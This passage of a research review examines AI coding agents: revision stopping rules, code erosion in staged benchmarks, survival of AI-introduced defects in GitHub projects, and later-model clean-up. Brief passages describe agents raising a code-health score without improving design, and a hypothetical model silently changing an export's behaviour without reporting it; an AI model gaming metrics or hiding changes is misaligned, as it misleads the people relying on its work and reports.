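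The available evidence therefore suggests that the remaining errors are harder, rather than that the models are poor at repair. But Li tested only three older models on one type of problem, so the results can't settle the question for current agents. A direct test would have every model repair the same errors, matched for difficulty.

Claude 3 Haiku recognised only 15 of its 148 wrong answers as wrong, but it corrected 43 of them when Li asked for a revision. In many of these cases, it probably just solved the problem again and happened to get it right. A model that changes its answers without recognising a mistake could also replace right answers with wrong ones. Li didn't measure that risk, because the models revised only wrong answers.

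Regardless of its skill at revising, a strong model also has less to gain from revision because it starts with fewer wrong answers to correct. DeepSeek corrected five answers in one round, so revising everything would have lowered its score if it had spoiled more than five of its 470 right answers. GPT-3.5 corrected 45, so it could spoil up to 45 of its 332 right answers without a net loss. As a model's first answers improve, the share of right answers it spoils has to fall quickly for revising every answer to remain worthwhile.

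### When to accept, start again or ask for help

If the chance that an answer is right exceeds the break-even point, f/(f + d), it is probably better to leave the answer alone, because another revision is more likely to do harm than good. With the rates from the first example, the break-even point is about 86%. A developer can estimate the rates by having the model revise a sample of past answers, including some known to be correct, and counting how many it repairs and how many it spoils.

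A check can also limit revision to the answers it flags as wrong. Suppose it flags 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, and the model revises only those. If the earlier rates hold for the flagged answers, the overall fix rate drops from 0.30 to 0.24, but the damage rate drops from 0.05 to 0.005. A model with an accuracy of 0.90 would then improve to about 0.92, instead of falling to 0.885. The benefit disappears if the check rejects most right answers, as GPT-4 did with the coloured networks. The model may also be more likely to change a right answer to a wrong one once a check has flagged it.

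An agent should accept a version when it passes all the checks for both the new requirement and the existing features. After that, a vague request to look for more problems gives the agent no new information and exposes working code to further edits. If a reviewer raises a specific objection, however, the agent can test it before changing anything. The harness should also keep each version that passed its checks, so that a bad final revision doesn't replace a better earlier one.

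When a check fails, one repair attempt is usually worth making, especially if the check identifies the error. Further attempts are harder to justify if the last one left the program or the error message unchanged. Starting again from the original request can then help the agent drop its earlier approach. This makes most sense for small pieces of work, where little is lost by starting over. On a large project, results from LongCLI-Bench suggest it is better to return to the last good version and continue from there, using the test results as feedback.

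A model that makes several fresh attempts at a problem needs a way to choose among them. If there is a reliable test, only one attempt has to pass. Otherwise, the most common answer can be chosen by majority vote, provided that the answers are easy to compare. When Huang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each mathematics problem nine times, a majority vote got 88.2% right, compared with 83.0% when three copies of the model debated over two rounds. But Stechly and colleagues found that voting barely helped GPT-4 with their puzzles. Voting can't help where the model makes the same mistake most of the time.

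If several independent attempts fail, the agent should pass the problem on, because *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* suggests that further repair by the same model is unlikely to succeed. A person can often help without writing the solution. Olausson and colleagues found that GPT-4 repaired 33.3% of faulty programs with its own explanations of the errors and 52.6% with a human programmer's. On LongCLI-Bench, Claude Code succeeded about as often with a plan at the start as with two rounds of test feedback, and took roughly a third of the time. But Feng and colleagues already had a worked solution to every task, so an ordinary user's plan might be less useful.

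None of these experiments compared complete stopping rules, and the right number of attempts will depend on how serious a failure would be. The charity could use a simple, cautious rule. The agent changes how the export counts partial refunds, then runs the staff member's example and all 146 existing tests. If the example gives 60 euros but the monthly summary is now wrong, the agent restores the old shared function and tries a change that affects only the export. If that fails too, or if nobody has written down how the monthly summary should treat refunds, the agent stops editing and asks the staff member.

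## What happens when an agent keeps building on its own code

The charity's cautious rule favours a change that affects only the export. This corrects the yearly total and leaves the monthly summary unchanged, so every test passes. But the application then has two pieces of code that calculate refunds differently, and this causes problems only when later requests come in.

### A patch and the cause it leaves in place

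Suppose the staff member next asks for thank-you letters to everyone who gave at least 100 euros in a year. The agent writes a new search that skips donations marked as refunded but ignores partial refunds, so a donor who gave 100 euros and got 40 back receives a letter. Somebody notices, and the agent changes the search to subtract partial refunds. Later the bank starts reversing disputed card payments, and the application records these in a third way. The agent now has to change the export, the summary and the letters, and any place it misses will use a wrong figure.

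Each patch removes a symptom but leaves the structural defect, which is that three features separately calculate how much of a donation the charity kept. To fix this, the agent would replace the three calculations with one function that all three features use. A new kind of refund would then need one change instead of three.

This is an example of refactoring, which means changing how code is organised without changing what it does. It takes extra work now, because the agent has to alter a summary that works. The refactored code passes the same tests as the patch, so the agent earns no credit for refactoring on a benchmark that ends after one task. Sequential benchmarks can show the difference because the agent has to meet new requirements by extending its earlier code.

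### Programs that grow in stages

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 36 programming problems, each divided into three to eight stages, for a total of 196 stages. The agent writes the first version from scratch. At each later stage it receives a new specification and its own earlier code, but not the earlier conversation. It never sees the tests. The specifications describe only what a user or another program would see, so the agent decides how to organise the code.

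In one problem, an agent has to build a tool that searches source code. The first stage covers only Python files, the second adds JavaScript and C++, and the fifth adds Go, Rust and Java. An agent that builds Python into every part of the tool will have to rewrite much of it, while an agent that keeps each language's rules separate can add new languages more easily.

The researchers tested 15 models. A stage counted as fully solved only if the program passed all the new tests and all those from earlier stages. No model solved every stage of any problem, and the best, GPT-5.5, fully solved 14.8% of the stages. Newer models have barely improved on that score. The leaderboard of Snorkel AI, a company that helped fund the benchmark, lists GPT-6 Astra at 16.3% and Claude Opus 5.5 at 14.3%.

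Results got worse as the programs grew. Agents passed all the core tests, which cover behaviour that the specification states or shows, in 64.6% of first stages but 35.5% of final ones. The share of stages where they passed every new test, including those for less obvious cases, fell from about 26% to 7%, calculated from the published ratios. The average cost of a stage more than doubled.

The agents' earlier decisions may have caused some of this decline, but later requirements can also be harder. It would help separate the two causes to give agents a well-designed program at a late stage and compare their results with those of agents building on their own code, but Orlanski and colleagues report no such comparison.

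### Measuring how the code got worse

Orlanski and colleagues measured two kinds of decline. Verbosity is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 patterns the researchers consider wasteful. Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complex functions. It depends on cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent routes through a function and rises with each added "if". The researchers combine this with the function's length:

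mass = complexity × √lines

erosion = mass of functions with a complexity above 10 / mass of all functions

Suppose a program has one function with a complexity of 12 and 100 lines, and four functions with a complexity of 4 and 25 lines each. The large function has a mass of 120 and the others have 20 each, so erosion is 120/200, or 0.60. If the agent adds the next feature to the large function and it grows to a complexity of 20 and 144 lines, its mass becomes 240 and erosion rises to 240/320, or 0.75.

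Erosion increased over the stages in 77% of the runs, and verbosity in 75.5%. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 started with a 38-line main function that used Python's standard tool for reading command-line options. By the eighth stage, the function had 240 lines and its complexity had risen from 13 to 92. The model had replaced the standard tool with its own loop, which handled seven options through seven nearly identical pairs of branches.

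Human-written code also decays. *SlopCodeBench* compares the agents' code with 473 open-source Python projects, and erosion averaged 0.34 in the projects and 0.68 in the agents' code. Among projects with enough history to measure, erosion rose in 53% and verbosity rose in 68%, the latter not far below the figure for agents. *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption* (2026) cites earlier research in which design problems in ordinary software persisted, accumulated and were hard to remove.

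Orlanski and colleagues also report that erosion grew five times as fast per step in the agents' code as in human projects. That ratio is hard to interpret because each agent step adds a whole feature, while a step in a human project is the gap between two sampled changes.

A more serious doubt is whether erosion makes later work harder. At the next stage, its correlation with the share of tests passed was −0.018, which is practically zero, and with cost it was 0.167. The number of lines of code predicted both better, with correlations of −0.212 and 0.502. The experiment therefore shows that agents concentrate complexity in a few functions, but not that this caused their later failures. Erosion could still make the code harder for people to read, which the benchmark doesn't measure.

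### Maintaining somebody else's project

The agents in *SlopCodeBench* start with an empty folder. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-CI*, start with an existing project and ask agents to bring it up to a later version. The 100 tasks come from 68 Python projects, and the two versions in a task are on average 233 days and 71 recorded changes apart. (The published collection has 226 tasks, according to *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (2026).)

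Each task runs for up to 20 rounds. In each round, an "architect" agent studies the tests the current code fails and writes up to five requirements. A "programmer" agent implements them without running the tests. The harness then tests the new code and the next round begins, so the programmer has to build on its own earlier changes as well as the original project.

The score for a round is the share of the gap the agents have closed. If the original code passes 100 tests, the later version passes 150, and the agents' code passes 130, the score is 30/50, or 0.6. A program that passes fewer tests than the original gets a negative score. The researchers combine the rounds into an EvoScore:

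EvoScore = Σ γⁱaᵢ / Σ γⁱ

Here *aᵢ* is the score after round *i*, and a value of γ above 1 gives later rounds more weight. Suppose one agent scores 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3 in three rounds, and another scores 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. Both average 0.5. With γ = 2, the EvoScore is 0.43 for the agent that got worse and 0.59 for the one that kept improving.

Chen and colleagues tested 20 models from eight developers. Newer models from the same developer always scored higher, but most models finished fewer than half of the tasks. Most also got through less than a quarter of the tasks without a regression, and only two Claude Opus models did so on more than half. Regressions became more frequent in later rounds for 12 of the 20 models, too small a majority to establish a general trend.

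EvoScore counts passing tests, so it measures design quality only indirectly. A low score in later rounds may mean that early shortcuts made later changes harder, or that the agents did the easy work first. Chen and colleagues found the steepest gains in the first four rounds and suggest that the remaining requirements were harder.

Chen and colleagues also compared the agents' code with the human developers' code on the tasks that agents solved. Fifteen of the 20 models did better than the developers on Pylint, a tool that checks conventions such as naming and line length. All 20 did worse on the Maintainability Index, which falls as code becomes larger and more complex. The agents changed fewer lines than the developers had, and Chen and colleagues conclude that the agents met the immediate requirement without putting effort into the code's structure.

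But the researchers had told them to do that. The programmer's instructions allowed only necessary changes and ruled out expanding the scope, so an agent that reorganised the code on its own initiative would have disobeyed them. *SlopCodeBench* used a similar but less strict main instruction, which told the agent to implement a program that fully met the specification and added, "That is all you need to do."

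Both benchmarks therefore mainly measure whether agents improve a design without being asked. Agents sometimes do this during ordinary bug fixing. *Refactoring Runaway* (2026) found refactoring in 21.43% of 3,691 agent patches, a somewhat lower rate than in patches by human developers.

### The claimed link between stronger models and bloated code

The blog post *Stronger Models, More Bloated Code* claims that stronger models write worse-organised code. If so, the problem may not disappear as models improve. The post also cites a correlation of 0.94 between the amount of code and the number of architectural defects. It dates the research to July 2026, but *AI-Generated Smells* (Zhu, Tsantalis and Rigby, 2026) reported it in May. The correlation and the claim about stronger models come from two separate experiments.

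To measure the correlation, Zhu and colleagues used MetaGPT, a system in which several agents take roles such as architect and engineer. MetaGPT built five applications, each to four increasingly demanding sets of requirements, for a total of 20 programs. An automatic tool then counted code smells, which are patterns that suggest a design problem even though the program may work. Architectural smells involve the relations between large parts of a program, such as two modules that depend on each other.

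One model, Qwen-Coder 480B, wrote all 20 programs, so the correlation can't be used to compare stronger and weaker models. It is also a rank correlation between program size and the total number of code smells, so it is high whenever larger programs have more smells in total, even if the number per line stays the same or falls.

| Lines of code | Architectural smells | Smells per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|
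| 1,000 | 10 | 10 |
| 2,000 | 16 | 8 |
| 4,000 | 24 | 6 |

The rank correlation between size and smells here is a perfect 1, even though the largest program has the fewest smells for its size. Zhu and colleagues recorded each program's size partly to adjust for it, but the published correlations use the raw counts. A correlation of 0.94 would be expected if agents made design mistakes at a steady rate, but it could also occur if the rate fell.

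The experiment also has no human-written programs for comparison. *Investigating The Smells of LLM Generated Code* (2025) included some and found that code smells increased with task complexity for people and for every model, with correlations above 0.9. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) found that the links between structural measures and defects were generally small after adjusting for the amount of code.

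The claim about stronger models rests on a test with 90 programming-contest problems, in which Zhu and colleagues counted functions that exceeded a length limit. Qwen-Coder 480B wrote 11, its smaller 30B version seven, Gemini 2.5 Pro five, DeepSeek-Coder two and Llama 3.3 none, compared with one in the human solutions. The counts are small and don't consistently rise with model strength, since Gemini wrote fewer than the smaller Qwen model. Zhu and colleagues also note that weaker models often failed before writing enough code to exceed the limit.

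*SlopCodeBench* found mixed results for newer models. Average erosion fell from 0.73 for GPT-5.2 Codex to 0.49 for GPT-5.5, which also solved the most stages, but it rose from 0.70 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.76 for Opus 4.7. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on code quality, also describes conflicting results. In one analysis, a newer model passed more tests but made more severe errors, while a related study found no direct link between a model's pass rate and the number of problems in its working solutions.

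### A weekend without supervision

A strong model can produce badly organised code if nobody intervenes. In *Astra for Coding*, Ronacher (2026) describes leaving GPT-6 Astra to build a modified version of the Python interpreter, the program that runs Python code. The model chose its own way of working, kept its own notes and gave tasks to subagents. After 35 hours, it had made 79 commits (saved sets of changes), added a net 75,000 lines and cost about $1,200. Ronacher stopped it and considered the result worthless.

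In some of the code, a shortcut became part of the design. The model wrote a function for its tests that selected an operation by number, and the list eventually grew to more than 70 operations. By the end, code outside the tests had begun to rely on that function. Elsewhere, the program called functions by their position in a list, such as item 6 or item 8, with no indication of what they did. The task names in the notes also got longer, from "1", "2" and "3" to "8b2c2b2b checkpoint1".

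This is one unusual run, and Ronacher says that prompting a model this way was foolish. But Ronacher has seen similar code from Astra in ordinary work, and found that earlier models left results that were easier to understand in comparable experiments. Ronacher suspects that training rewards short code for tool calls and that the habit spreads to code the model saves, but cannot confirm this without access to the training. Ronacher concedes that such code might suit a project that only agents will ever need to understand.

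### When somebody asks for better design

Orlanski and colleagues tried two other instructions with three models. The "anti-slop" instruction listed faults to avoid, such as huge functions, heavy nesting and needless checks. The "plan-first" instruction told the agent to plan, write a simple solution, make sure it was correct, and then refactor it.

| Model and measure | Plain instruction | Anti-slop | Plan-first |
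|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex, stages fully solved | 11.2% | 11.2% | 8.2% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, erosion | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5.4, stages fully solved | 10.7% | 9.2% | 9.7% |
| GPT-5.4, erosion | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| GPT-5.5, stages fully solved | 14.8% | 9.2% | 8.2% |
| GPT-5.5, erosion | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.29 |

Both instructions made the code much less eroded, which shows that the models could write better-organised code than they did by default. But in most cases erosion still grew from stage to stage. Only GPT-5.4 with the anti-slop instruction ended with better code than it started with. That instruction also told agents at later stages to focus only on the new features, which may have discouraged them from repairing old code. The plan-first instruction asked for refactoring at every stage and erosion still grew, which is better evidence that the agents found repair difficult.

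The cleaner programs also solved fewer stages in most cases. With the anti-slop instruction, GPT-5.5 solved 18 of 196 stages, down from 29. Chance may explain part of this, because the published results list only one run per condition and a single early mistake can cause every later stage to fail.

Repeatedly asking agents to refactor doesn't seem to help much. *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026) found that recognised refactoring operations, including simple ones such as renaming, made up only 7.2% to 20.6% of the changes agents made in response to such requests, depending on the model. The agents added more than they removed, and they sometimes undid and then repeated their own edits, much as models did when they repeatedly revised short programs.

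Measuring the code's health gives an agent a more definite target. In *From Cosmetic to Structural* (2026), an agent given a basic request typically made one patch, often mostly renaming, and stopped. When it had a tool that scored the code's health, it reorganised functions, checked the score and continued. In one run, the first change lowered the score from 8.95 to 7.83 before a second raised it to 9.24. A harness that rejected every change that lowered the score would have prevented that improvement.

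But an agent can also improve a score without improving the design. *Metrics-in-the-Loop* (2026) gave agents feedback on complexity while they worked on the *SlopCodeBench* problems, which removed nearly all the erosion that remained when agents got only a reminder. The paper then took every eligible function that was called only once and moved its code back to where it was called. For three of the models, only 8% to 18% of the improvement remained, because most of it had come from splitting large functions. Some of that splitting may be useful, and other measures that the agents couldn't see also improved. But in the charity's application, an agent could split the export into five tidy functions and still leave three separate calculations of refunds.

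Somebody has to recognise that kind of defect before it can be removed. In *You can just choose how many bugs you want now*, Lawson reports from experience that an agent in a loop of review and repair adds one "epicycle" per bug. The term refers to the extra circles that ancient astronomers added to their model of the planets whenever its predictions were wrong, which made the predictions more accurate but the model more complicated. Lawson finds that agents are poor at simplifying code in ways that would make the epicycles unnecessary, and so asks them, "How can we make this simpler?" Lawson also asks whether the code has a fundamental flaw that should be fixed before the individual bugs.

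For an agent, carrying out a large structural change may be easier than deciding which one to make. *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent* (2026) describes a single case in which a person directed an agent to remove a basic assumption from a program of about 717,000 lines. The work touched 189 files in three days. Repeated audits found about 85 problems in the written plan and 116 in the new code, continuing until two in a row found nothing. Nobody ran the program or reviewed the code during that time, so the two clean audits are weak evidence that the result was free of defects. The agent also didn't have to discover the structural problem, because the person had already identified it and the plan specified what should replace the assumption.

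## Whether defects written by AI are later removed in real projects

In the staged benchmarks, an agent builds only on its own earlier code, and nobody else repairs it. Real projects have maintainers, reviewers, automatic checks and often several agents, any of which might remove a defect or delete the feature that contains it. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) examines how often defects disappear from public projects on GitHub, a site that stores code and the history of its changes. The title refers to technical debt, which means shortcuts that save time now but make later work harder.

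### Following an issue to the latest version

Liu and colleagues first identified code that AI tools had helped to write. Each commit carries an author's name, an email address, an account and a message, and many coding tools leave a mark in one of these, such as a line naming the tool as co-author. The researchers searched public activity from January 2024 to March 2026 for such marks, then searched the full history of each project where they found one. They kept projects that had at least 100 stars (bookmarks from GitHub users) and contained Python, JavaScript or TypeScript code, and studied only the five assistants with the most commits: GitHub Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini and Devin. After they excluded commits they couldn't analyse, 302,579 commits from 6,299 projects remained.

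Two of the researchers checked 100 commits by hand. One was no longer on GitHub, and the marks on the other 99 were genuine. A mark shows that the tool took part, but a person may have edited the code before saving it. The study does not include code from tools that left no mark.

The researchers then used static analysis, in which a program searches code for suspicious patterns without running it, to check each changed file before and after the commit. They counted an issue as introduced if it appeared only in the later version and was on a line the commit had changed. In the project Firecrawl, for example, Devin added a call that used an undefined variable named "cache", so the program would crash when it reached that line.

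Finally, the researchers looked for each issue in the latest version of the project. Line numbers shift as people edit a file, so the researchers matched issues by fault type and surrounding code, and tracked renamed files.

| Type of issue | Introduced | Share | A common example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code smells | 432,748 | 89.3% | An error handler that catches every kind of failure |
| Correctness issues | 28,931 | 6.0% | A variable that doesn't exist |
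| Security issues | 22,687 | 4.7% | A file path built from unchecked input |
| All | 484,366 | 100% | |

Only 9.1% of the commits introduced any issues, but those commits introduced an average of 17.5 each. Of the 464,900 issues the researchers could track, 105,364 (22.7%) were still present in the latest version.

An issue's age made little difference to whether it survived. The survival rate was 21.3% for issues less than three months old, 28.2% and 19.4% for the two middle groups, and 22.8% for those more than nine months old. If projects removed issues at a steady pace, the oldest group would have the lowest rate. The figures are consistent with most issues disappearing early and the rest tending to stay. However, the older issues come from earlier tools and partly different projects, so the comparison can't establish this.

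### What the survival rate leaves out

The researchers also checked 99 of the issues by hand. They judged 85 to be real and the rest to be false alarms from the analysis tools. The automatic method had correctly identified whether the issue survived in 84 of the 99 cases.

The published accuracy scores imply that 48 of these 99 issues were still present, about twice the overall rate of 22.7%. The researchers took the issues from commits they had already verified, which may have given small commits more weight than in the full count. If a few huge commits added thousands of issues that soon disappeared, the overall rate would be low even if issues in ordinary commits survived much more often. The sample is too small to settle this, but it is a reason not to treat 22.7% as the chance that a typical issue in AI-written code survives.

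An issue can disappear without being fixed. Liu and colleagues count an issue as resolved if somebody deleted or completely rewrote the file that contained it. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) followed lines of code in 215 projects and found that file deletion is common. When a line from Devin changed or disappeared, it was because somebody deleted the whole file in 29.2% of cases, compared with 27.8% for lines written by people and 15.5% for lines from agents that work under closer human supervision, such as Copilot. Liu and colleagues also searched every branch of each project, so some issues may have been on branches that were never merged into the main code.

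Liu and colleagues did not compare AI-written code with human-written code because developers may use AI without leaving a mark, which makes purely human commits hard to identify. Their results therefore can't show whether issues introduced by AI last longer than those introduced by people.

### What AI commits removed

The same commits also fixed 439,817 code smells, slightly more than the 432,748 they introduced. But they introduced about 1.5 times as many security issues as they fixed, and they also introduced more correctness issues than they fixed. Liu and colleagues suggest that code smells follow simple, repetitive patterns, while security and correctness issues require a better understanding of what the program does.

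These totals don't show that AI tools fix the issues they introduce. The tools may have fixed issues in code that people wrote years earlier, while the issues they introduced remained. For example, an agent could remove 100 unused variables from an old file and add 100 to a new one, and the totals would balance.

The small surplus of fixed code smells, 7,069, may also depend on how the researchers counted. They counted an old issue as fixed if they couldn't match it to one at the same or a nearby line after the commit. But they counted an unmatched issue in the new version as introduced only if the commit had changed its line. If a commit inserted several hundred lines at the top of a file, an unchanged issue further down could move too far to match, and would then count as fixed but not as introduced. The paper doesn't report how often this happened. The surplus is only 1.6% of the number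 introduced, so a modest error of this kind could reverse it.

### Who repaired what

Liu and colleagues did not record who removed each issue, but they describe several cases. In Stirling-PDF, a maintainer removed an unused variable the day after Claude introduced it. In Firecrawl, a maintainer took 42 days to fix the call that used the missing "cache". In ArchiveBox, Claude Code wrote an error handler that silently ignored failures, and a commit fixed it within hours. That commit's title refers to review comments from "cubic-dev-ai", an automated reviewer, so a tool may have found the problem, regardless of who fixed it.

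A fourth case shows how hard it can be to tell who repaired a defect. In the project hysteria2, Copilot wrote a command that could let an attacker add their own commands. According to the example's caption, a Copilot-assisted commit fixed it, but according to the main text, a human developer did. Both could be right if a developer used Copilot to make the change. A study that classifies every repair as either "human" or "AI" would have no category for this.

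In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) recorded who made the original change and who repaired it. They tracked pull requests by five agents that had been merged into popular projects. For each one, they looked for a later pull request, within 30 days, that was labelled as a fix and changed at least one of the same files. People and a language model then judged whether the later change repaired something the earlier one had introduced. The researchers rechecked 60 of the model's positive verdicts and found that 54 were right.

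Of 4,505 agent pull requests with a full 30 days of history, 203 (4.5%) received a verified fix. In the same projects over the same period, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' pull requests as for people's (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). Most of the fixes to agents' pull requests came from the same agent that opened the original.

| Original author | Fixed by a person | Fixed by another agent | Fixed by the same agent | All verified fixes |
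|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 48 | 3 | 74 (59%) | 125 |
| Devin | 21 | 3 | 64 (73%) | 88 |
| GitHub Copilot | 2 | 0 | 38 (95%) | 40 |
| All five agents | 72 | 8 | 183 (70%) | 263 |

People, for their part, opened 89.1% of the fixes to human pull requests.

The table is weak evidence that agents notice their own mistakes. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues recorded who opened each fix but not who found the fault. A developer may have found the error, described it and told the agent to repair it, as happened in most of the resolved cases that Tang and colleagues collected. "The same agent" also means the same product, which may have been running a newer model by the time of the fix. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues also left out defects that nobody fixed within 30 days, so their study can't show what share of all defects agents repair.

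Rahman, Begoug and Shihab found that people made most of the changes to agent-written code in the projects they studied, however the changes were counted. This seems to contradict Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, but most code changes are not bug fixes, so agents could still make most of the repairs. The two studies also identify authors differently. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues looked at who opened the pull request, while Rahman, Begoug and Shihab looked at who made each commit. Codex usually commits under the developer's own account, and fewer than 2% of its commits carry any mark identifying it, so a count of commits would attribute much of its work to people.

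### Why studies of later repairs disagree

Other comparisons of agents with people also conflict. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026), which covers 182 repositories, found that fixing faults made up more of the maintenance on agent-written code than on human-written code, though agent-written code did not need uniformly more maintenance. Agent-written code also introduced more security weaknesses. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) traced bug fixes back to the changes that caused the bugs and found no link between agents and a higher risk of defects.

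*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) checked who had made the previous change to a file whenever a person fixed a bug in it. Claude Code had made that change only a third as often as its share of the project's commits would predict. The measure counts only repairs by people, so the low figure could mean that Claude Code introduced fewer bugs or that it usually repaired its own, as the agents in Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' study did.

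Identifying which changes are repairs is also difficult. The study that found no higher risk identified bug fixes by words such as "fix" and "failure" in the commit message. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab describe a commit that only reformatted 128 lines of Devin's code to pass an automatic style check. Its message began with "fix", so keyword rules counted it as a defect repair. Agreement with human labels, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.38 for keyword rules and between 0.69 and 0.71 for three language models. Agreement between two people was 0.68.

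The same commit shows why large line counts can mislead. One formatting change altered 128 lines, so those lines are not 128 independent pieces of evidence. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab made 22 comparisons between Devin's code and human code across projects. When they treated every line as independent, 15 of the comparisons showed people or agents changing Devin's code significantly sooner. When they allowed for lines in the same project changing together, only three did, no more than they would expect by chance.

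### A study that would settle the matter

A decisive study would record who wrote each defect and who, if anyone, repaired it. The two most relevant studies each provide part of this information.

| Information about each defect | Liu and colleagues | Takerngsaksiri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Whether an agent or a person wrote it | AI-marked commits only | Yes, by pull request |
| Whether it is still there if nobody fixed it | Yes | No |
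| Who found it | No | No |
| Who repaired it | No | Yes, by pull request |
| Whether its removal was a deliberate repair | No | Yes |
| Whether the repair caused a new defect | No | No |

Researchers could use Liu and colleagues' data to fill in some of the missing information. For each issue that disappeared, they could find the commit that removed it, look for signs of an AI tool, and check whether the commit repaired the code or deleted it. People would have to review a sample, partly because static analysis misses faults such as the charity's wrong total.

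The authorship records would need more detail than GitHub now provides. They should name the model version, so that readers can tell whether an agent repaired its own work or a later model repaired an earlier one's. They should also include a category for joint work and record whether a user, a test, a reviewer or the agent itself first found the fault. Projects would probably have to save this information as the work happens, because it is hard to reconstruct afterwards.

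The study would also need to cover many projects and include defects written by people in those same projects. Only 31 of the projects that Rahman, Begoug and Shihab studied contained both Devin's code and human code. In those 31, they could have detected a difference only if one kind of code changed about three times as fast as the other.

### Newer models and older AI-written code

A more limited experiment is to give a newer model flawed code from an older one. Belozerov, Barclay and Sami (2025), in *Secure Coding with AI*, did this with DevGPT, a collection of developers' ChatGPT conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They ran four static analysis tools on 2,315 pieces of code in C, C++ and C#, reviewed the most relevant warnings by hand, and confirmed 56 vulnerabilities in 48 files.

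Only 31 of the 56 were in code that GPT had written, and the other 25 were in code that users had pasted into the conversation. In September 2025, the researchers asked three newer models to find and fix the security problems in each file. The counts below are totals of the paper's results for individual vulnerabilities and differ by one or two from some of its summary tables.

| Model | Found in GPT's code (of 31) | Repaired in GPT's code (of 31) | Found in users' code (of 25) | Repaired in users' code (of 25) |
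|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 26 | 22 | 20 | 20 |
| GPT-5 | 23 | 23 | 21 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 26 | 24 | 19 | 19 |

The newer models repaired between 71% and 77% of the vulnerabilities in the older models' code. A year earlier, on a smaller set of files, GPT-4o had found 45% of the vulnerabilities in GPT-written code and 80% of those in users' code, a gap that had disappeared by 2025.

Some of the improvement may not be real, because Belozerov and colleagues put their paper and data online between the two experiments and the newer models may have learned from them. The vulnerabilities were also ones that existing tools could detect, in code snippets averaging about 19 lines. A model working on a whole project would have to find the relevant lines first.

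The models also reported many problems that the researchers had not confirmed. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 each listed four types of weakness in a file that contained only one harmless line, which wrote a message to an error log. All the models changed another function even though it already limited how much data it copied. The prompt included the words "must find security issues", which may have encouraged this.

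The researchers judged the repairs by reading the new code and rerunning the analysis tools. Many of the original fragments were incomplete and could not run, so the experiment can't show whether the repairs preserved everything else the code did.

### Leaving the clean-up to later models

A developer might use results like these to justify accepting poor code today, because careful work may seem wasteful if a better model can clean up the code cheaply next year.

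One argument for waiting is that models are getting better at finding bugs. Besides the DevGPT results, Anthropic's researchers found that newer Claude models could identify many more logic bugs from code alone. A later model may also be able to read a whole project at once and notice that three features calculate refunds separately, while an earlier model saw only the function it was editing.

Rewriting code has also become cheaper, and Lopopolo's team at OpenAI already leaves much of its clean-up to scheduled background agents. In *Slop Is Not Necessarily The Future*, which Willison (2026) quotes, the programmer Soohoon Choi predicts that competition will favour models that write good code, because good code is cheaper to generate and maintain. This gives a reason to expect better tools, but Choi does not claim in that passage that anybody will use them to repair old code.

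Waiting can also avoid unnecessary work. Most of the issues that Liu and colleagues tracked had disappeared by the end of the study, some because the whole file was gone. If the charity tries the export for a month and then drops it, a careful redesign would have been wasted. Ronacher concedes that code that only agents will maintain may not need to be easy for people to read.

Liu and colleagues argue instead that AI-written technical debt can become a long-term burden, noting that the number of surviving issues in their data had passed 100,000 by February 2026. That total was bound to rise as more people used the tools, so it doesn't show that clean-up is falling behind. The issues that survived for more than nine months are better evidence of a lasting burden. Newer models came out during that time, but in many cases either nobody used them to remove the issue or the models failed to remove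 it.

Even a much better model may lack the information it needs, because code shows what a program does but not always what somebody wanted it to do. A model that reads the charity's export in 2028 will find code that ignores partial refunds and tests that match it. It could reasonably conclude that the charity wanted a total of donations before partial refunds. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues raise a related concern about ownership. When a developer leaves a human team, an experienced colleague who knows the code can take it over. If an agent writes and repairs the code itself, no person gains that experience, and the company behind the agent may later withdraw the model.

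By then, people may also depend on the faulty behaviour. Suppose the charity's accountant notices in the first year that the export is too high and starts subtracting partial refunds by hand. Two years later, a new model corrects the export without reporting the change. The accountant still subtracts the refunds, so the total is now too low, even though the code matches the original request and every test could pass. To avoid this, somebody has to find out who uses the output before changing it.

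Large clean-ups can also cause regressions, which were common in the *SWE-CI* experiment. The needless edits in the DevGPT study are a lesser concern, but any change to sound code can introduce a fault. Better models will probably make fewer such mistakes, but cleaning up a whole project involves thousands of edits, and somebody has to check the result. In *Can AI find and repair insecure code?*, an article about the DevGPT study, the researchers say manual checking was their main bottleneck, even though they were working with short fragments.

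Some defects also cause harm before anyone removes them. Attackers can exploit a security flaw on the day it appears, and they have access to better bug-finding models too. If the charity has already sent donors letters with the wrong totals, fixing the export won't correct those letters.

The argument for waiting is therefore much stronger for some defects than for others. An unused variable does little harm, and a later model can remove it without knowing anything about the charity. The charity should not wait to close a possible route for attackers. The three separate refund calculations fall in between, because a later model could probably combine them, but only if it can find out what each total is supposed to mean. The charity can make that easier with little effort by saving the original request, the worked example of a 40-euro refund and a note of who uses the export.

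## Training models to check and correct themselves

The case for leaving defects for later models to fix depends on developers being able to train those models to check and repair work better. Unlike prompts and harnesses, which use abilities a model already has, training changes the model. Researchers have trained models to repair their answers, judge them accurately, and report honestly on what they did.

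### Why copied corrections teach little

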